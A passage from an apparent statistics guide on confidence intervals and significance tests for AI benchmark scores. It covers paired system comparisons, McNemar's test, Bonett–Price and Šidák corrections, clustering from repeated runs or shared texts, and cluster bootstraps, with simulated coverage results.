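The skewness of the differences between two systems' scores depends on which items each system passes, as well as on their pass rates. Suppose A passes 95% of items and B passes 90%, so their scores have skewnesses of −4.13 and −2.67. If 8% of the items are passed only by A and 3% only by B, the differences have a skewness of 0.96, and Cochran's rule requires 23 items. If A instead passes everything that B passes and another 5% of the items, the skewness is 4.13 and the rule requires about 430.

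Cochran's rule makes 23 items seem more adequate than they are, because it doesn't account for the gaps between possible results. On average, the two systems would disagree on only two or three of those items. In 7% of samples they would disagree on none, and the t interval would be the single point 0. Subtracting one system's score from the other's on each item therefore helps most when scores can take many values.

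### Partial credit and rubric scores

Arawjo's paired simulations confirm this. They used the same score distributions as for one system, but also varied the true difference and how closely the two systems' scores agreed. Each combination had 300 repetitions, so its coverage estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Averages over many combinations are more precise. With 15 items, the average coverages were:

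| Method | Partial credit | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| BCa bootstrap | 0.911 | 0.893 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| t | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Logit-t | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With 15 partial-credit items, the t interval's coverage was only 0.879 for a single system, so subtracting one system's scores from the other's removed nearly all of its error. The percentile bootstrap improved less, from 0.862 to 0.917, because its intervals are still too narrow after subtraction. The BCa bootstrap's intervals are also too narrow, and it has no advantage to offset this because subtraction leaves little skewness to correct. With 100 items, all five methods had coverage between 0.943 and 0.951 for both kinds of score.

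The logit-t interval was much better than the t interval for one system, but it is hardly better for partial-credit differences. Its main advantage is in the worst cases for rubric scores, where its lowest coverage was 0.890, compared with 0.740 for the t interval and 0.373 for the studentised bootstrap. These cases probably involve systems that get the same rubric score on almost every item, so few of the differences are nonzero. An evaluator can see this in the data before choosing a method.

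### Pass/fail scores: McNemar's test

In the 20-item example, the 14 items on which A and B agree contain no information about which system is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the other 6. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B.

The two systems disagree on six items, and A wins five of them. A fair coin tossed six times gives a split of 5–1 or 6–0, in either direction, with probability (6 + 1 + 1 + 6)/64 = 0.22. This is the *exact p-value*, the probability of a result at least this uneven if there were no true difference. The *mid-p-value* includes only half the probability of the observed 5–1 split, in either direction, which gives (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/64 = 0.125. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results on the 20 items do not establish that A is better.

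The exact version is too cautious for small samples, although textbooks traditionally recommend it for them. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the false-positive rate, which is how often a test finds a difference when there is none, for 9,595 combinations of sample size, pass rate and agreement. This rate should be close to 5%. With 10 to 30 pairs, it averaged 0.9% for the exact test and 2.1% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate did not exceed 5% in any of the combinations, although no theorem guarantees this.

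Because the exact test is too cautious, it needs more data than the mid-p test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 percentage points, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test. In one of their examples, doctors tested the airways of 21 children before and after a transplant. Seven children became hyper-responsive and one stopped being so. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p-value is 0.039.

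### The Bonett–Price interval

McNemar's test does not indicate how large the difference might be. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simple interval that does. It adds two invented items to the data, one that only A passes and one that only B passes, and then applies the normal formula. If b is the number of items that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, the interval, as Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write it out, is

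(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96 × √( b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2) ) / (n + 2)

With n = 20, b = 5 and c = 1, this is 0.182 ± 1.96 × 0.123, or [−0.06, 0.42]. The invented items move the estimate slightly towards 0. The percentile bootstrap gives [0, 0.40] or [0, 0.45], depending on the random draws.

For the transplant data, the software page *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* gives a Bonett–Price interval of [−0.51, −0.01], which excludes 0 and so agrees with the mid-p test. The interval and the test can disagree in borderline cases. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* notes that Tango's score interval, which is more complicated, always agrees with the large-sample version of McNemar's test.

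The invented items matter most when one system wins every disagreement. Suppose that, out of 20 items, A passes four that B fails, and B passes none that A fails. The paired t interval is [0.01, 0.39], which suggests that A is better. But if the two systems were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same system 12.5% of the time, so the evidence is weak. The Bonett–Price interval is [−0.02, 0.39], which includes 0. The t interval is misleading here because it is calculated as if B could never win, although a sample of 20 items could easily miss B's wins.

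When the two systems agree on every item in a sample, the t and bootstrap intervals shrink to the single point 0. Suppose A passes 5% of items that B fails, and the two systems get the same result on all other items. Then 46% of samples of 15 items would show no disagreement, and both intervals would miss the true difference of 0.05. In those samples, the Bonett–Price interval would run from −0.16 to 0.16, which includes the true difference.

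Arawjo's simulations show how much this matters for pass/fail scores:

| Method | Coverage, n = 15 | Coverage, n = 100 | Lowest in any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCa bootstrap | 0.551 | 0.856 | 0.010 |
| Studentised bootstrap | 0.591 | 0.879 | 0.030 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.629 | 0.886 | 0.010 |
| May–Johnson, with a minimum width | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.800 |
| Bonett–Price | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.917 |

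Most of the simulated pass rates are close to 0 or 1, as in the simulations for one system, and Arawjo added a dozen cases with very lopsided disagreements. The bootstraps would do better on a test of medium difficulty with many disagreements in both directions.

With 15 items, the Bonett–Price interval has coverage well above 95%, so it is wider than necessary and will miss some real differences. The May–Johnson interval, another formula for paired pass rates, was about 18% narrower on average over all sample sizes, and its coverage was closer to 95%. Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case. Rejecting it as a default is reasonable, since users would rarely know that they were in such a case.

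### False-positive rates

A method can have poor coverage and still rarely report a difference that doesn't exist. Arawjo measured this separately by simulating pairs of systems without a true difference:

| Test | Partial credit, n = 20 | Partial credit, n = 100 | Rubric, n = 20 | Rubric, n = 100 | Pass/fail, n = 20 | Pass/fail, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
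| Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| McNemar, mid-p | | | | | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| McNemar, exact | | | | | 0.3% | 1.8% |

*False-positive rates at a nominal 5%.*

For partial credit and rubric scores, the paired t test's false-positive rate is almost exactly 5%. The bootstrap test's rate is too high for partial credit with 20 items, as expected from an interval that is too narrow. The bootstrap test also detects real differences slightly more often than the t test (58% versus 54% of the time for partial credit), but this is partly because it is more likely to report a difference whether or not one exists.

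On pass/fail scores, the bootstrap interval often misses the true difference, yet the bootstrap test has fewer false positives than it should. This is probably because the interval can shrink to just 0, which is correct when there is no true difference but wrong when there is a small one. A low false-positive rate is therefore not evidence that a method's error bars are wide enough.

Some combinations did much worse than the average. The highest pass/fail rate in any combination was 8.3% for the paired t test, 11.0% for the bootstrap and 19.0% for the studentised bootstrap. With only 300 repetitions per combination, the highest of several hundred observed rates could reach about 9% by chance even if every true rate were 5%. Chance could therefore explain the t test's result, but the studentised bootstrap's rate is far too high to be due to chance.

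### A Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired pass/fail scores. They drew both pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew a correlation that was usually positive because the same items tend to be difficult for every system. For each item, they drew two correlated normal values, one per system, and counted a value above 0 as a pass. The normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference had coverage far below the stated level when there were few items.

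Their Bayesian interval starts with 10,000 random guesses, each made up of two pass rates and a correlation. It weights each guess by how probable it makes the observed numbers of joint passes, joint failures and wins for each system, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two pass rates. Its coverage was close to the stated level, but the true values came from the distribution the method assumes, as in their main experiment with one system.

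Arawjo's simulations are a more independent test. The paired Bayesian interval's coverage was 0.986 with 15 items and 0.957 with 100, and 0.890 at its lowest. That is nearly as good as Bonett–Price and much better than any bootstrap. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, probably because few of the 10,000 guesses then fit the data well. More guesses should help, but Bonett–Price needs only one line of arithmetic.

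The Bayesian approach is also attractive because it gives a probability that one system is better. Bowyer and colleagues offer a simpler version that ignores the pairing and starts with all pass rates equally plausible. If A passes 17 out of 20 and B passes 13 out of 20, this version gives a probability of about 92% that A is better. They prefer the paired version because its intervals can be narrower.

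### Many systems at once

Comparing every pair of systems takes six intervals for four systems and 45 for ten. Even if each interval has 95% coverage, the chance that at least one misses the true difference is much higher than 5%.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good systems on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent. It was lower because the pairs share systems, so false differences tend to occur together.

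The *Šidák correction* raises the level of each interval so that all of them contain their targets at once with 95% probability. For m comparisons, the level is 0.95^(1/m). With six comparisons that is 99.15%, and the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.63. The estimates stay the same, but the intervals become wider:

| Systems | Pairs | Level of each interval | Extra width, many items | Extra width, t interval with 20 items |
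|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.3% | 22% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.15% | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.49% | 43% | 51% |
| 10 | 45 | 99.89% | 66% | 83% |

Intervals widen more with few items because the t distribution has longer tails than the normal, and higher confidence levels use critical values further out in those tails. If A and B in the 20-item example were two of four systems, their Bonett–Price interval would widen from [−0.06, 0.42] to [−0.14, 0.50]. In the 100-item example, where A won all eight disagreements, the interval would widen from [0.02, 0.14] to [0.00, 0.16] and just include 0.

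The better-known *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons and gives almost the same multipliers. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, it reduced the rate of false differences from 19.2% to 4.2%. In the same paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 shared questions, it reduced the number of significant differences from five to three of the 15 pairwise differences.

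Šidák's calculation treats the comparisons as independent. For normally distributed estimates, correlation between them can only raise the chance that all the intervals are correct, so the corrected intervals are safe but somewhat wide. Some bootstrap methods try to avoid the extra width by estimating the correlation from the data. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 items, the intervals from one such method, max-T, contained all the true pass/fail differences at once only 78% of the time, compared with 99.5% for Šidák-corrected Bonett–Price intervals. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for fewer than 100 items, where its average coverage was at least 95% for every type of score and sample size.

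A correction for multiple comparisons can't fix intervals that are individually unsound. For example, if two systems get the same score on every item, every percentile of the bootstrapped difference is 0, so raising the confidence level doesn't widen the percentile interval.

The number of comparisons depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Ranking ten systems against one another involves all 45 pairs. Testing whether a new system beats any of nine older ones involves only nine, which reduces the extra interval width with many items from 66% to 41%. The evaluator has to choose before seeing the scores, because looking through 45 differences and reporting only the largest still counts as 45 comparisons.

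## Repeated runs and related questions

The methods so far assume that episodes are independent. Two common test designs break this assumption. In one, the system attempts every item several times. A system that solves an item once will probably solve it again, so a second run adds less information than a new item would. In the other, several questions share a text, a software environment or a scenario, and a system that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong.

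In both designs the episodes form *clusters*, groups within which scores tend to be similar. An interval for the average over new items or new texts is usually too narrow if it is computed without accounting for the clusters.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has J clusters of m episodes each. Every episode has variance σ², any two episodes in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. The sum of the scores in one cluster then has variance

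mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first term comes from the m episodes themselves. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different episodes, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². Adding up J such clusters and dividing by (Jm)² gives the variance of the average score:

σ²/(Jm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual variance for Jm independent episodes. The second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which equals the share of the score variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't change the variance. If ρ is 1, all the episodes in a cluster have the same score, and the design effect is m.

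Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent episodes that would determine the average equally well. A naive 95% interval, which treats the episodes as independent, extends only 1.96/√(design effect) true standard errors to each side. Two examples show how much coverage this costs:

| | Ten texts, six questions each | 30 items, five runs each |
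|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 60 | 150 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Design effect | 2.5 | 4 |
| Effective sample size | 24 | 38 |
| Reach of the naive interval, in true standard errors | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| Coverage of the naive interval | 79% | 67% |

The correlation of 0.75 in the second example is realistic. Arawjo measured the same median correlation by running six models five times each on nine benchmarks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 0.744 by running language models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of those problems.

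Zhou and colleagues also checked the coverage by simulating systems that resembled three of their models and calculating a Wilson interval from all 495 runs as if the runs were independent. The intervals contained the average over new problems 60% to 72% of the time, compared with the 63% to 71% that the design effect predicts.

Questions that share a text can have a large design effect even when their correlation is lower, because a text may have many questions. Miller calculated standard errors with and without an adjustment for clusters on three large tests:

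| Test | Questions | Clusters | Adjusted standard error ÷ naive one | Implied intraclass correlation | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 48% |
| MGSM (the same maths questions in many languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 70% |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 93% |

*The last two columns follow from the design effect if all clusters in a test are the same size.*

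A large number of questions doesn't help here. DROP has nearly 10,000, but by this estimate they are worth only about 1,000 independent ones.

Clusters cause this problem when the evaluator draws whole clusters, as when a benchmark's authors choose a text and then write questions about it. Anglin simulated drawing individual texts instead, taking 1,200 at random from a population in which 2,000 people had each written 60. Unadjusted intervals had coverage of about 95%, although some people contributed more than one text.

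### Estimating the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is specific to a system and a test, because it depends on both how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistent the agent is (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 among the models that Zhou and colleagues ran on the same problems.

For clusters of equal size, the usual estimate starts with the ratio

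F = m × (variance of the cluster averages) / (average variance within clusters)

and the estimated correlation is (F − 1)/(F + m − 1).

Estimates of the correlation within clusters are imprecise when there are few clusters. With ten texts, six questions per text and a true correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.15 by the standard approximation for normal scores. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends a standard error of at most 0.03. By the same approximation, reaching 0.03 takes about 110 items when the correlation is 0.75 and each item is run five times.

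A rough estimate still helps in deciding whether to spend money on more runs or more items. With J items, the effective sample size cannot exceed J/ρ, however many runs there are. In the example with 30 items and a correlation of 0.75, the limit is 40. One run of each item is equivalent to 30 independent episodes and five runs are equivalent to 38, so the 120 extra episodes add as much as about eight new items would. For the median model in the study by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by at most 14%.

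Repeated runs can be more useful for comparing two systems than for scoring one. Subtracting one system's scores from the other's removes much of the variance between items, but none of the variance between runs. Suppose each system has an intraclass correlation of 0.75, and the items' average scores for the two systems have a correlation of 0.9. The paired differences then have an intraclass correlation of 0.23, and unlimited runs could narrow the interval for the difference by about half.

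In Miller's planning example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time is 12.9 percentage points with one run per question and 6.8 with ten. These figures reflect the correction of the arithmetic error described in the section on paired differences.

### When only the runs should vary

If the target is the average over new runs of the same items, the differences between items are not sampling error. The evaluator then needs only the variation between runs:

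1. Calculate the variance of each item's scores across its m runs, dividing by m − 1.
2. Average these variances over the items.
3. Divide by the total number of episodes and take the square root. This is the standard error.

This is the right calculation for a developer who wants to know whether a software update changed an agent's score on a fixed set of tasks, or for a researcher trying to reproduce a published score. It requires at least two runs of each item.

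An interval for new runs of the same problems can be much narrower than one for new problems. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, with a margin of about ±2 points for new runs of the same 99 problems and ±9 points for new problems. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave ±4 points, which is wrong for both targets. In the simulations, the interval for the same problems contained the average for those problems 91% to 95% of the time, but the average over new problems only 12% to 48% of the time.

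Another method for the same target is to average the system's scores within each complete run and calculate a t interval from the run averages. Five runs give four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.776 and the interval is usually wider. But this interval accounts for anything that raises or lowers all the scores in a run together, such as a temporary fault in the test environment. The item-by-item calculation assumes there are no such effects.

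The run-only interval is too narrow to support a claim about ability in general. The blog post *Abuse-Bootstrapping-for-Narrower-Confidence-Intervals no Jutsu* (cstorm125, 2026) illustrates this with eight simulated runs on 4,000 questions. Resampling the questions gave a margin of ±1.58 points, while resampling only the runs of each question gave ±0.81.

A further mistake reduced the margin to ±0.12. The standard deviation of bootstrap averages is already a standard error, but the calculation also divided it by √30, the square root of the number of resamples. With intervals this narrow, comparing two identical models gave a significant difference about 40% of the time.

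### A t interval for cluster averages

For new items or new texts, the simplest remedy is to turn each cluster into a single number:

1. Average the scores within each cluster.
2. Calculate the average and the standard deviation of the J cluster averages.
3. Divide the standard deviation by √J to get the standard error.
4. Use the t multiplier with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose a system answers six questions on each of ten texts, and the numbers of correct answers are

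6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1

It passes 38 of the 60 questions, or 63%. The averages for the ten texts have a standard deviation of 0.322, so the standard error is 0.322/√10 = 0.102. The t interval is 0.633 ± 2.262 × 0.102, or [0.40, 0.86]. A normal interval that treats the 60 answers as independent is [0.51, 0.76], about half as wide.

Calculating a t interval from the cluster averages doesn't require separate estimates of the intraclass correlation or of the variation between runs or questions within each cluster, because the differences between the averages already reflect both. For 30 items with five runs each, the evaluator calculates 30 item averages and uses 29 degrees of freedom. The t interval's usual weaknesses remain. For example, if the system passes every run of every item, the interval is a single point.

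When the clusters differ in size, the average of the cluster averages weights each text equally, whereas a benchmark score usually weights each question equally. The two averages can differ noticeably if texts with many questions are harder than others.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors keep the ordinary average over all questions and correct only its standard error. Miller takes the method from the social sciences and gives this formula:

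SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ(c) Σ(i) Σ(j≠i) (s(i,c) − s̄)(s(j,c) − s̄) ]

Here SE is the naive standard error, n is the total number of questions, s(i,c) is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum covers every pair of different questions within the same cluster. If both scores in a pair lie on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations from it is positive, which increases the clustered standard error.

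A calculation that is easier to do by hand gives almost the same result. We add up each cluster's differences from the overall average, square each total, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In the example, the texts average 3.8 correct answers each, so the totals are 2.2, 2.2, 1.2 and so on. Their squares add up to 33.6, and √33.6/60 = 0.097.

With few clusters, this standard error is slightly too small. When all J clusters are the same size, it is √((J − 1)/J) times the standard error of the cluster averages, the same factor that makes the percentile bootstrap too narrow. Miller also uses the multiplier 1.96, which doesn't account for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from ten clusters. The resulting interval for the ten texts is [0.44, 0.82], 18% shorter than the t interval for the text averages. If the text averages were normally distributed, the shorter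 interval's coverage would be about 90%.

Multiplying the standard error by √(J/(J − 1)) and using the t multiplier with J − 1 degrees of freedom corrects both faults and restores the interval [0.40, 0.86]. The tests in Miller's table have at least 250 clusters, so neither correction would matter there.

The clustered standard error can also be far too small by chance. If the system answered exactly four of the six questions correctly on every text, the deviations from the mean would sum to 0 within each cluster, and the standard error in the hand calculation would also be 0. With three or four texts, nearly equal scores across texts are common enough to matter.

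The same formula works for comparing two systems. The evaluator replaces each score with the paired difference on that question.

### A Wilson interval with an effective sample size

For pass/fail scores, an evaluator can keep the advantages of the Wilson interval by putting an effective sample size into its formula. Anglin describes two versions. The first divides the number of episodes by the estimated design effect. The second also multiplies the result by

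(1.96 / t multiplier with J − 1 degrees of freedom)²

which allows for the small number of clusters.

In the example, F is 3.73 and the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.31, so the design effect is 2.56 and the effective sample size is 23.4. The second adjustment reduces the effective sample size to 17.6, which gives a Wilson interval of [0.40, 0.81] for the pass rate of 63%. The lower limit is nearly the same as that of the t interval for the text averages, but the upper limit is smaller because the Wilson formula moves the interval towards 50%.

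The same two adjustments work for the Agresti–Coull interval. Both intervals have positive width even when all the episodes pass, but the evaluator then cannot estimate the intraclass correlation and has to take a value from similar tests.

### Bootstraps for clusters

An ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem. If the evaluator puts all 60 answers in one list and redraws 60 with replacement, each resample contains answers from a random mixture of texts. This doesn't account for the main source of uncertainty in the average, which is that a different set of texts might have contained more hard ones. The standard deviation of the resample averages is 0.062, close to the naive standard error of 0.063. Drawing more resamples would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

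The *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole clusters:

1. Draw J clusters at random from the J observed clusters, with replacement.
2. Keep all the episodes of each drawn cluster. A cluster that comes up twice contributes all its episodes twice.
3. Calculate the average score.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

After choosing a cluster, the *hierarchical bootstrap* also draws m episodes with replacement from the m episodes in that cluster. For the ten texts, the cluster bootstrap gives about [0.44, 0.82] and the hierarchical bootstrap about [0.42, 0.84]. Both intervals are shorter than the t interval because the percentile method doesn't adjust for having only ten clusters.

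### Simulations with few clusters

Anglin tested these methods in a simulation of text classification. The classifier's probability of labeling a text correctly varied across people in the population, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. The samples contained between 5 and 50 people, with 1,000 samples of each size, and each person contributed either about three or about 30 texts.

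With about 30 texts per person, the design effect is 4.2, although the correlation is low. The unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time on average, close to the 66% that the design effect predicts. With 20 people, the adjusted methods had these coverages:

| Method, 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size only | 0.930 |
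| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and degrees of freedom | 0.947 |
| Regularised cluster bootstrap | 0.917 |
| Regularised hierarchical bootstrap | 0.947 |

The regularised bootstraps add one invented person with one correct and one incorrect label before resampling. Without this addition, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 0.95 and was below 0.90 for samples of fewer than 20 people, so even 600 texts can be a small sample if they come from few people.

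With about three texts per person, the ranking of the methods changed. The regularised cluster bootstrap had coverage close to 0.95, while the regularised hierarchical bootstrap had coverage consistently above 0.95, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The ordinary bootstrap was closer to 0.95 here because the design effect was only 1.2, but its coverage was still about 0.92 even after regularisation.

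Anglin recommends the regularised cluster bootstrap when there are about three texts per person, and the fully adjusted formulas when there are more. The hierarchical version of the bootstrap is recommended for statistics such as F1, which have no such formula. These recommendations are based on a single combination of pass rate and correlation, so they are less reliable for tests with different values.

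Bowyer and colleagues examined stronger clustering. In their simulation, a random parameter d determined how much pass rates varied between tasks. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6 for the values they drew. Neither the naive normal interval nor the cluster-robust one had the right coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

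This Bayesian method works like their method for paired scores, but it estimates the overall pass rate and d. The true values again came from the distribution the method assumes, so the result favours it.

The failure of the cluster-robust interval is better evidence. This failure is expected, because the interval uses 1.96 with few clusters and its standard error can shrink to zero. Bowyer and colleagues write that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. The Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals with both adjustments are candidates, but the experiment did not include them.

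### Five ways to resample repeated runs

In 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed published a comparison of five bootstrap methods for repeated runs. They simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. The table gives the results for 200 inputs. All methods except the first used five runs of each input, and each coverage rate comes from 2,000 simulated tests.

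| Method | What a resample contains | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run per input | 200 redrawn inputs | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Single draw | redrawn inputs with one of their five runs | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster | redrawn inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Hierarchical | redrawn inputs with five redrawn runs | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Most common answer | redrawn inputs with one combined answer | 0.0% | 0.089 |

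The cluster bootstrap clearly outperformed every other method except a normal interval calculated from the 200 input averages, which did equally well, with coverage of 94.7% and a width of 0.059. Resampling therefore had no advantage for a plain average.

The single-draw method describes the uncertainty of one run per input, although the reported average uses five. The last method has a more basic flaw because it measures a different quantity. If there are only two possible labels and each run has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. A reasonably short interval around 78% will rarely contain 70%.

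These results appear to contradict Anglin's, where the hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap with 20 people and 30 texts each. Two errors of opposite sign explain both. The first makes the hierarchical bootstrap too wide. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the differences between item averages already include the randomness of the runs, and redrawing the runs adds most of that randomness a second time. Relative to the correct variance, the addition is about

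(m − 1)(1 − ρ) / ( m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

The second error is the narrowness of every percentile bootstrap when it has few clusters to redraw. The next table compares the two errors:

| Simulation | Clusters | Episodes per cluster | ρ | Extra width from redrawing episodes | Width lost through few clusters | Coverage, cluster | Coverage, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 31% | 1% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
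| Zhou and colleagues | 99 | 5 | 0.76 | 2% | 2% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Anglin | 20 | about 30 | 0.11 | 10% | 9% | 91.7% | 94.7% |

*The two width columns are calculated from the formulas. Anglin's bootstraps are the regularised versions.*

In the last row, the errors happen to cancel. With about three texts per person instead of 30, redrawing the texts would add 22% to the interval's width, more than twice the width lost by having only 20 clusters, which is why the hierarchical version's intervals were too wide there. Its good coverage with 30 texts doesn't show that it is correct in general. The t multiplier corrects directly for having few clusters, whatever the correlation within them.

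Indeed's correlation of 0.025 is unusually low because all simulated inputs with the same true label were equally difficult. At a correlation of 0.75, redrawing five runs adds about 2% to the interval's width, so the choice between the two bootstraps hardly matters for a typical benchmark with repeated runs. The choice matters more when an agent's results vary a lot from run to run.

*RevengeBench* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct game-playing programs from their behaviour. It uses a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples the target programs and then the runs for each. In three of its five games, the ranking of the targets by difficulty changed considerably between runs, so the intervals for those games are probably too wide, unless there are few enough targets to offset the extra width.

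### More than two levels

Some tests have clusters within clusters, such as several runs of each question and several questions about each text. The evaluator should then cluster at the highest level that is randomly drawn under the target's definition, here the texts. Averaging the scores within each text, or redrawing whole texts, accounts for the dependence between questions and between runs. Clustering by question alone would leave out the dependence between questions on the same text.

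METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. When METR introduced this measure in 2025, it calculated confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that resampled families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. For each resample, METR refitted the curve relating success to task length and calculated a new time horizon. It used the middle 95% of these time horizons as the interval.

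The t interval for cluster averages doesn't apply directly to a time horizon, which is not an average score, so a bootstrap is a natural choice. Redrawing the families is the most important step if tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* likewise found adequate coverage only when the bootstrap redrew the broadest level. The lower two draws in METR's method widen the interval by repeating some variation that the families already contain, while having few families would narrow it. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without a simulation based on METR's own tasks.

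## Tests on recorded evaluation results

In the simulations, average coverage depended heavily on which scores the researcher invented. With recorded results from real systems, the researcher doesn't have to invent any.

### Small samples from a large record

The method has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of real scores, such as a model's results on thousands of questions, and treat its average as the target.
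2. Draw a small sample from the set, say 15 scores, and calculate each interval.
3. Check which intervals contain the average of the whole set.
4. Repeat many times. The share of intervals that contain it is the coverage.

Recorded scores have the skewness, gaps and ties that real systems produce, which can be hard to guess. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained the learning algorithm DQN 1,000 times on a simple control task. Most runs ended with a score near −450 and some near −250, so few scored close to the average of about −425.

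But the large set of recorded results is only a sample. If one training run in 500 fails badly, a record of 200 runs has a 67% chance of containing no such failure, and a test based on that record would give such failures a probability of zero. The test's results also apply only to systems and tasks like the recorded ones.

The way of drawing matters too. If the researcher draws with replacement, the record works like an invented distribution with a realistic shape. If the researcher draws n of N scores without replacement, the sample is a noticeable part of the set whose average it is supposed to estimate, so the two averages tend to be too close. The standard deviation of the sample average shrinks by a factor of

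√(1 − n/N)

while the intervals keep their usual width. With 10 scores from a set of 200, this raises the coverage of an otherwise perfect interval from 95% to 95.6%. With 50 scores from the same set, coverage rises to 97.6%. Tests of this kind are therefore most reliable when the sample is a small part of the record.

### Language-model benchmarks

Arawjo applied the method to two collections of results. The first consists of 15 model–benchmark pairs, such as GPT-4o on CulturalBench, from OpenEval, a dataset of item-by-item results. The second comes from running six models on nine benchmarks, five times each, with the evaluation framework Inspect AI. Five of the OpenEval pairs have partial-credit scores, and in three of those the score measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text. There are no rubric scores, because Arawjo had trouble finding large benchmarks that use them.

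The coverages for a single system, with one run per item, were:

| Method | Partial credit, n = 15 | Partial credit, n = 100 | Pass/fail, n = 15 | Pass/fail, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.916 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.953 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.832 | 0.959 |
| t | 0.934 | 0.966 | 0.861 | 0.953 |
| Logit-t | 0.959 | 0.970 | | |
| Wilson | | | 0.961 | 0.962 |

With 15 episodes, these methods rank in the same order on recorded results as on invented scores, but the weaker ones do much better. The t interval's coverage rises from 0.879 to 0.934 for partial credit and from 0.722 to 0.861 for pass/fail scores.

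For pass/fail scores, the likely reason is that the recorded pass rates are less extreme. The t interval's coverage of 0.861 is close to the 0.84 it would have if all pass rates were equally likely. The Wilson intervals were also wider on the recorded results, averaging 0.246 compared with 0.209 on the invented ones, and a Wilson interval is widest when half the episodes pass. Arawjo left out one model's results on one benchmark because the model's accuracy was near zero, where the t interval does worst. Including those results would have lowered the t interval's average coverage by only about one percentage point if every combination of model and benchmark counted equally.

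The explanation for partial credit is probably similar. Several of the invented distributions had most of their scores at or near one end of the scale, while text-similarity scores usually fall between the two ends.

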